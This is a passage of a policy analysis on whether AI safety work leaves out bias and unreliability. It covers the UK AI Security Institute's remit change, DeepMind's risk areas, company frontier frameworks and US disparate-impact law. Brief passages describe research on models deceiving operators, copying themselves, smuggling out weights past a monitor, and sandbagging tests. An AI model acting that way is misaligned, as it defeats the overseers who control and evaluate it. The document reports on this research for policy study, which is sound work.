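- Societal impacts, including manipulation, harm to privacy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to get past them.
- Loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

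Biased outputs and loss of control can both happen without an attacker, so the plan was much broader than a threat model. At a UK Parliament hearing, Matt Clifford, who helped organise Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, agreed that bias and discrimination were "dimensions of safety".

The AI Safety Institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute also invited grant applications on whether AI used in transport or emergency services could reinforce society's biases.

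Even then, DSIT made clear that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If its researchers had found that a model marked down women's CVs, they could have told the developer and the government, but they could not have ordered a change.

### The letter of 24 February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He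 also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle wrote that DSIT was addressing those issues elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, which helped the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. AI assurance means testing an AI system and giving the people who rely on it evidence of how it performs, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts.

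Kyle also warned in the letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", with no attacker involved, as well as from people misusing them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Criticism had already started by then. On the day of Kyle's speech, the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which objected that the new focus covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator". AI that runs a power grid or trades in financial markets could malfunction without being attacked. The group compared the change to worrying only about who is flying an aircraft and ignoring whether the aircraft is safe. Kyle's letter answered part of this objection by continuing to address the models themselves.

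The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was more worried about bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Meyer asked the government who might monitor bias now that the government's institute would not, and had received no answer when the article appeared.

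### Had the institute ever focused on bias?

Ministers denied that much had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that it had focused on security from the start.

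They had a point about priorities, since bias was one of several topics within one of the four areas in the 2023 plan. Under the plan, the institute would also build on the work of other organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. But the plan did include bias, and the government had publicised this when it launched the institute. Critics could therefore object to its removal even if they accepted that it was never central.

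The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written under the new name, also weakens the claim that only harms with a perpetrator remained in scope. It covers six areas of risk. Three of them (cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science) mostly concern people who use AI to do harm, but the other three are broader.

The autonomous systems team studies whether models can escape human control and whether they are inclined to try. It built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. One task tests whether a model can smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job that another model monitors. The team also studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do.

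The human influence team runs experiments on whether AI can manipulate people, including through emotional attachment to a chatbot. The societal resilience team, which was new in 2025, plans to track harms that emerge as AI spreads through society. These include overreliance on AI, health risks from unreliable outputs, job losses and markets destabilised by interactions between many AI agents. The team intends to gather usage data, interview people and observe them at work, then advise policymakers. Britain was still committed to this kind of work in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) included "furthering societal resilience" among its aims.

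So the agenda covers unreliability, misaligned objectives and structural harm, but not discrimination, the fourth disputed kind of failure. The institute chooses its topics partly by whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and a hiring tool that scores women slightly lower is unlikely to qualify. A tool that overlooks an applicant's skills is also unlikely to qualify, since the agenda mentions unreliable outputs only where they endanger health or security.

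### What became of the Fairness Innovation Challenge

The Challenge was a grant competition that DSIT launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The equality and data protection regulators supported it. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the competition gave just over £465,000 to four projects, on AI in universities, finance, hospitals and recruitment. It ended in March 2025, weeks after Kyle named it as one of the ways DSIT was addressing bias.

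The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, so it receives as much in about two and a half days as the whole Challenge paid out. The two are different kinds of programme. Small grants can pay for a useful prototype, while the institute employs more than 100 technical staff. But a grant scheme with an end date cannot keep checking new models as they appear.

The projects also gave DSIT reasons to continue. All four found some bias in the systems they examined. DSIT reported that organisations struggle to obtain the data on race, sex and other characteristics that they need to detect bias, and lack guidance on how to measure fairness. Some technical corrections may break equality law, for example if they favour a disadvantaged group so much that this amounts to positive discrimination. The projects produced tools and guidance, including free software for testing recruitment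 systems, but left employers to decide whether to use them. The head of one company that worked on the recruitment project called for "standardised oversight".

### What became of assurance

The assurance work has lasted longer, but it has moved repeatedly. It had belonged to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and served as a hub for government work on the responsible use of technology. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced in January that DSIT was dividing the unit among three teams. Assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and work on responsible AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online services for the state. The unit argued that this would put its specialists closer to the people introducing AI. The division also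 left DSIT without a dedicated hub for work on bias when Kyle wrote the letter a month later.

In September 2025 DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for companies that check other companies' AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the roadmap aims to professionalise the market and boost innovation, with the help of an £11 million fund. In June 2026 techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI and set out the skills they need.

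In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. He moved the institute, AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026) reports that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, went to the business department.

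| Work | Home in February 2025 | Home after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced AI models | AI Security Institute, in DSIT | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office |
| Grants for research on bias | Fairness Innovation Challenge, in DSIT | None: the Challenge ended in March 2025 |
| Responsible AI in the public sector | Government Digital Service, in DSIT | Government Digital Service, in the culture department |
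| AI assurance in the wider economy | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | Partly the National Physical Laboratory, under the business department |

The government's fact sheet on these changes does not mention AI assurance or bias. A small team may still be responsible for them, because a fact sheet about whole departments may leave out small teams. Some assurance work clearly continues. In September 2026, the National Physical Laboratory opened a call for evidence to decide which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement, part of the £11 million fund, should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

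Better measurement would help an employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool is biased. As Crick points out, a system that does well on one set of data may behave differently with other data or other users. But a centre for measurement, a voluntary code and a larger market for audits only make it easier to check for bias, so an employer who doesn't ask for a check may never get one.

The split also makes it harder to hold one minister responsible. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that neither department has the Government Digital Service. If the responsible-AI team stayed with that service, one department now encourages public bodies to adopt AI while another advises them on using it responsibly.

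### What the regulators can do

Britain also has regulators whose legal duties cover discrimination, regardless of changes to government departments. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law against employers and service providers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law when AI systems use personal data, as most hiring tools do. Both gave evidence in February 2026 to the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

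The ICO told the committee that it had enough power to step in where personal data was involved. New legislation was about to let it demand technical reports and compel witnesses to answer questions. Organisations planning especially risky uses of personal data must consult the ICO first. An official from Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of an AI harm that none of the three regulators covered. This testimony is good evidence for the view that harms without an attacker already have owners.

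The EHRC was less confident, mainly because of its budget. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said the government had set that budget at £17.1 million in 2012, the minimum the commission then needed to carry out its legal functions, and had frozen it since. She described this as a 35% cut, and said the commission would do much more on AI if it could afford to. The budget covers all of the commission's work on equality and human rights, and is about a quarter of what the AI Security Institute receives.

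Neither regulator can block an AI product before it goes on sale. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) also reports that the regulators are short of resources and capacity, not legal powers, which makes much of their enforcement reactive. Reactive enforcement works badly for a small bias in hiring scores, because rejected applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain.

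Stephenson also described a failure of reliability. HMRC, the tax authority, had tried to catch people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the people had not left permanently and were entitled to the money. Some had probably come home through Ireland, so the records showed them leaving but not returning. Stephenson suggested that areas such as social security might need extra regulation, because they are less regulated than healthcare.

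In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that many regulators had responsibility for some AI harms but nobody coordinated them, so some people would be harmed and get no redress. It also found that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. The committee called for an AI law and a new regulator, though several of the regulators' own witnesses had put more weight on funding and coordination among existing bodies.

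### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards body. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that the institute could soon face staff cuts, and that a narrow definition of safety might leave out bias in AI decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against dividing AI problems too rigidly into bias and everything else. But he also doubted that the new labels would matter much, because earlier policy had been "largely ineffective anyway".

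The United States changed more than the label. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement, which dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST wanted from them. NIST also asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Kyle had moved bias to other programmes, whereas NIST kept the word but used it to mean political slant instead of systems disadvantaging people because of their race or sex. Someone could measure and correct a model's political slant without learning anything about how it ranks job applicants.

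In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department asked it to make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI would also look for backdoors in foreign AI systems. Most of these priorities involve an attacker or a hostile state, so CAISI's stated remit is closer to a threat model than the British institute's is.

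### Which harms still have an owner?

Britain still has a strong research body for misuse and misaligned models, the AI Security Institute, but it has little power. The institute tests new models only because companies let it. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legal power to demand access to models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no adequate power to stop a release. Without such powers, the institute would have to persuade the developer to act if it found a dangerously misaligned model.

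Structural harm has never had an owner. The societal resilience team improved matters by giving someone the job of studying it, but no one in this account can order ten employers to stop relying on the same hiring tool. There is a similar gap in responsibility for everyday unreliability. The institute looks for failures that threaten health or security, and the regulators can act when an error breaks equality or data protection law, but nobody has the general job of finding hiring tools that simply choose badly.

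Work on discrimination lost the most from the change. The EHRC and the ICO still cover it, and they have legal powers and can hold an employer to account, so Birtwistle's fear that nobody would address bias was too strong. But the government's best-funded AI testing programme dropped it, and the grant scheme that ministers offered instead ended almost at once, which put Kyle's assurance that DSIT was already addressing bias out of date within weeks.

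Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should now help build Britain's assurance industry, because no other public body is better placed to do it. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen its mandate. Assurance is one of the two kinds of work that Kyle cited as a reason the institute could leave bias to others, and this change would bring it back to the institute.

The lack of an attacker does not by itself explain why bias was dropped. Misaligned models, unreliable medical advice and markets disrupted by interacting agents can also cause harm without an attacker, and the British institute kept all of them on its agenda.

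## Is the attacker to blame for the gap, or the focus on catastrophe?

AI safety work may leave out bias because it is not catastrophic, rather than because it lacks an attacker. This would fit Britain's AI Security Institute, which kept several risks that need no attacker and chose its topics partly by how severe they could be. An organisation that selects risks by whether there is an attacker will work on small frauds and ignore a disastrous accident, while one that selects by severity will do the opposite. Both will ignore a hiring tool that scores women slightly lower, so only other harms can show which explanation is right.

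### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that affects which defences are needed.

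| Risk area | What happens | What drives it | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | No |
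| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | No |

Shah and colleagues include both areas that have an adversary and exclude both that don't. Their reasons are mixed, although the split looks purely attacker-centred.

Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they concede that this is partly because "severe harm is a very high bar". They also suggest guarding against AI mistakes by using more capable models, keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme, checking an AI's actions automatically, and releasing AI gradually.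 They treat the absence of an adversary only as a reason to expect less damage. That expectation could be wrong, given Khlaaf's doubts that anyone can yet quantify such failures.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because each one often needs its own solution, which may be a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create. Their reason is, in effect, that a developer lacks the power to own these risks, which has little to do with attackers or severity.

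The paper classes discrimination as misalignment, which is in scope, and gives the example of software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. Misalignment requires the AI to cause harm knowingly, but the paper counts an AI as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. A hiring tool that has learned to mark down women is therefore misaligned, but an AI that jokes about death with a user who happens to be at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was.

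The plan still leaves such a tool out, because it covers only what could "significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues explain that developers must prevent severe harms before anyone has seen them happen, but can observe other harms before deciding what to do. They add that those other risks are also important. But waiting to observe a harm, such as a small bias in hiring, works only if somebody is looking for it.

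### A report that dropped bias and kept scams

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Britain's technology secretary cited when he narrowed the institute's remit, has also become narrower. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

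Neither explanation fits what the new edition covers. It has sections on eight kinds of risk, and only four concern malicious use. The others cover unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, so a topic did not need an attacker to be included. The report also covers AI-assisted scams and blackmail, which are serious for their victims but not catastrophic, so severity did not decide what was included either. Bengio and colleagues give the familiar explanation that broader concerns are someone else's job, saying that they want to complement other assessments of those concerns, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

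### What safety researchers study

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) propose a third explanation, that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed. They argue that racism against Black people has had catastrophic effects. To see whether safety research addresses this racism, they had a language model classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

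Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The method creates part of this separation, because the model used each paper's title and abstract to give it just one of four labels (ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning). The ethics label was for research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. The safety label was for work on keeping highly capable systems to their developers' aims, understanding how they function, and preventing misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on racial bias in chatbots therefore usually went to ethics. The count of papers that mention harm to people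 has a similar problem. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not qualify, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could count as mentioning no harm to people.

Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do, counting robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% under safety and 10% under ethics. The rest went to the other two groups.

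Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on them, because the labels decide which papers count as safety papers. The other two are stronger. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which publish only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English described the problem as one of ethics, although the filters are safety measures. The two fields are therefore separate, but the headline percentages exaggerate the separation.

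The study is weaker evidence about the cause, because Silva and Oduro did not measure how severe each harm was. They therefore cannot show whether researchers neglect racial harm because of who suffers it or because they consider it less severe. Their results also cast some doubt on the catastrophe explanation, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The study may undercount such work because it covered only the conferences' main tracks and left out workshops, preprints and industry reports. Even so, 72% of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to break them, or how to train them to behave.

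Researchers' methods may contribute to the gap as much as their fears do. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems in use. Automated tests can find some bias, as the experiments with swapped names on CVs did, but they cannot show who was hired. Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

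### What triggers a company's safety plan

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

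Silva and Oduro find that these frameworks mostly have triggers for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have none for discrimination. Loss of control needs no outside attacker, so severity explains this list better than intent does.

The frameworks' reliance on capability thresholds also makes them poorly suited to catching bias. A threshold suits a danger that appears as models become more capable, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, but discrimination doesn't follow that pattern. Gao and colleagues found a bias towards White names in GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model, while some of its successors showed no significant gap. A company that waits for a model to reach a threshold could miss a bias that was already there.

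Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, the frameworks of the chipmaker Nvidia and of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards that Nvidia's most advanced models might present, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the model's overall score. A 5 requires a detailed risk assessment and a committee's approval, whether or not anyone has found discrimination. Silva and Oduro misstate the trigger when they say that discrimination on this scale leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee.

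A frontier model gets a 5 automatically, so the committee would have to approve it even if it were perfectly fair. A narrow hiring tool might never reach the committee. Text generation scores 2 for capability, and a model that only answers requests scores 1 for autonomy. Nvidia's illustrative list of uses does not include hiring, but if hiring also scored 2 or less, the engineers would only have to document their test results.

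The detailed assessment also scores each hazard, using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The maximum score is 64, and a higher score means a greater risk. Suppose a hiring tool has a bias that is highly probable (4), permanent (2), gradual in its effects (0.5), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1). It scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. If the same bias took effect instantly, its speed of onset would score 2 instead of 0.5, and the total would be 32. The formula therefore gives slow harms a lower score, and it has no term for how many people they affect or how badly. Simkin and colleagues do recommend public tests for biased language, but set no score that a model must reach. They also say that Nvidia is not currently developing any frontier models.

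Cohere (2025) goes further and puts hiring at the top of its table of possible harms. Its example is a model whose CV summaries lead managers to discriminate. Cohere classes this harm as unintentional and rates its likelihood and severity as high. It rates malware and child sexual abuse material as at least as severe, but unlikely in the workplaces that use its models. It also recognises that a model could harm people by being too cautious, for example by refusing to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

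Cohere still uses security methods, including threat models, OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS, to find risks to its systems. But it rejects the focus on catastrophe because it considers research into such risks still immature, and it prefers to manage risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". This is some of the best evidence that the focus on catastrophe is to blame for the gap, because a company that calls itself "security-first" included discrimination among the risks it manages once it stopped ranking them by their worst conceivable outcome. However, Cohere is only one company, and it has a commercial motive to address discrimination, since its customers may have legal duties not to discriminate.

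Cohere also comes closer than Nvidia to naming an owner. Its chief executive gives the chief scientist authority to decide whether a model is ready for release. The new model must show no "significant regressions" from the previous one on measures that include BOLD, a public test for biased language. A model as biased as its predecessor would pass, and a series of models could each get slightly worse and still pass if no single step counted as significant.

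BOLD also tests the text a model writes, not an employer's hiring decisions. When customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, Cohere cannot see their data and expects them to do the monitoring, so it might never learn of harm from a biased model that it could fix.

### Should safety mean preventing any harm?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, however minor the harm. Their definition would cover bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism and runaway AI.

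Their first argument is that the catastrophic definition doesn't describe the field. Much of what people already call safety research, such as studies of robustness or of how models work internally, concerns existing systems and has no special link to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro's count of 28 papers supports this point. Catastrophic and other harms also have overlapping causes. For example, a language model can produce both bomb-making instructions and hate speech because its training text contained such material.

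Their second argument is practical. Researchers and funders who want to reduce harm should compare projects by how much harm each would prevent. A rule that puts catastrophes first excludes some good projects before anyone has compared them. It also lets companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harms they cause now.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want research on both kinds of harm to appear at the same conferences.

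The argument is persuasive about what the word should mean, but less so about what would happen if people adopted that meaning. It depends on a merged field judging projects on their merits. In practice bias would compete with pandemics for one budget, and the people in charge might still decide that bias matters less. Britain tried something similar in 2023 by giving one institute both subjects, but ministers removed bias from its remit 15 months later. Shah and colleagues also make a fair point that dangers that must not occur even once need different methods from those that people can measure and correct. That difference may also justify separate teams, as long as each kind of danger has one.

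Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wider definition of safety also covers only part of what an owner does. It includes looking for harms and fixing them, but largely excludes accountability, which they regard as mainly a matter of justice for those already harmed.

### How much each explanation accounts for

The table compares the choices in Google DeepMind's plan, the 2026 international report and most company frameworks.

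| Harm | Attacker? | Catastrophic? | Google DeepMind's plan | International report | Most company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Ordinary AI scams | Yes | No | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Loss of control over a model | Disputed | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Major power cut caused by an AI's mistake | No | Possibly | Left out | Included, as unreliability | Left out |
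| Biased hiring | No | No | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The focus on catastrophe explains most of what AI developers' plans leave out. The plans omit ordinary scams, even though these have an attacker, and include loss of control, where the danger can come from the model itself. The lack of an attacker plays a smaller part, mainly in Google DeepMind's confidence that ordinary engineering will handle mistakes.

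In the security catalogues, the gap comes from the focus on attackers. MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI 100-2 include attacks that fall far short of catastrophe, but neither covers accidents, however severe. The case of Britain's AI Security Institute is mixed. It works on fraud but not on bias, and neither is usually catastrophic, so severity cannot fully explain that choice.

Biased hiring is the only harm in the table that all three leave out, and it involves neither an attacker nor a catastrophe. Dropping only one of those criteria would therefore not be enough to cover it. A security team that began to cover accidents would still miss the bias if it looked only for catastrophes, and so would a safety team that began to cover smaller harms but looked only for attacks.

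## Who answers for discriminatory or unreliable AI when nobody attacked it?

Anti-discrimination law is the best support for the claim that harms without an attacker already have owners. In the United States, Britain and the EU, an employer can break the law by using a biased hiring tool even if nobody meant any harm. But most of this law is enforced only after somebody complains, and since April 2025 the US government has been withdrawing from cases of unintentional discrimination. People harmed by unreliable AI have less protection, and it comes mainly from consumer and product law.

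### Discrimination nobody intended

US law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact depends on results. A neutral-looking rule or system can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend it to.

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971, in a case against the Duke Power Company. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by US Justice Department lawyers who want to narrow the doctrine, recounts that the company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements shut out more Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination,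 but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions were no defence. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 1991.

A case now has three steps. Applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm.

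Suppose the job-ranking tool scores women lower. Rejected women would have to show that the scoring, rather than another part of the process, reduced their chances. The employer could reply that the scores predict good work, and the women could then argue that another version of the tool picks equally good staff without scoring women lower. Nobody would have to find an attacker, or even explain why the model produced the lower scores.

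### How big a gap counts?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, adopted guidelines with other agencies in 1978 that include a simple test known as the four-fifths rule. As the EEOC (2024) sets it out, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group:

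Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, which is below the guideline's threshold of 0.8. The tool would have to pass at least 48 women to meet the guideline.

The rule is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores sample size. If the tool passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but an unbiased tool would produce a gap at least that large by chance about two times in three. With 100 men and 100 women and the same pass rates, this would happen less than once in a hundred times. The guidelines therefore allow the agency to disregard a large gap based on small numbers, and to act on a smaller one that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

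The result also depends on how selective the tool is. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. If a model with that gap advanced 50% of the White-named candidates, the ratio would be 47.88 ÷ 50 = 0.96, well above the guideline. If it advanced only 10% of them, the ratio would be 7.88 ÷ 10 = 0.79, below the guideline. A small bias is therefore a bigger concern when an employer uses AI to pick twenty people from a thousand than when it uses AI to remove a few hopeless applications.

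Under the guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection methods affect each race and sex. If an employer has no such records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agency may infer adverse impact, so employers have something close to a duty to check for it. But when the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agency does not usually expect the employer to check each stage. A biased screening tool could therefore go unexamined because interviewers happened to favour the group it scored lower.

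### The agency that withdrew

The EEOC had started to apply these rules to AI, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employers might assess adverse impact from AI hiring tools. In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order directing all federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact law.

The EEOC complied that September. The Associated Press' *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that an internal memo told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) adds that there were limited exceptions and that workers would have 90 days to sue after receiving a letter from the agency. Those workers lost a publicly funded investigation. The Associated Press points out that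 the EEOC, unlike private lawyers, can compel an employer to hand over information early. This matters a great deal with AI because the employer and the vendor hold the scores.

In June 2026 the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) made the policy formal. The agency will not start or continue any disparate-impact lawsuit, and will eliminate the theory from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible". It argues that its resources are limited and that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious. The EEOC does have to choose among cases. It receives more than 80,000 complaints a year on average, and the law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive lawsuits filed in the year to September 2026. But it now chooses partly by intent, and an attacker-centred threat model leaves out unintentional bias for the same reason.

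The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), writes that the executive order makes it difficult to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. The EEOC is also giving up some of its means of finding bias. In July 2026 it proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforce (EEOC, 2026), and it plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines. Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, with the change effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

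### Would fixing the bias be discrimination?

The Justice Department's lawyers have a serious argument for this retreat. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit may start choosing people by race to even out the results. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that doing so was itself discrimination.

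The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. It would presume selection procedures are related to the job and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. A tool that compares CVs with a job description would nearly always pass that test, even if it scored women lower and predicted job performance poorly.

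The opinion also treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer that had the model retrained to reduce a gap it found could be breaking the law. The EEOC's enforcement plan lists sharing employees' race or sex data outside human resources and legal staff among practices that may point to discrimination, so an employer might reasonably hesitate to give such data to the engineers who could test the tool.

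Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies dispute this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. The majority in that case faulted the city for acting without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact lawsuit, so an employer with good evidence of bias is in a better position than New Haven was.

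The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and neither it nor the executive order can repeal an act of Congress. The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes that the opinion is "not an obituary" for disparate impact. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) likewise advises employers that liability will survive even if the guidelines don't.

### The case against Workday

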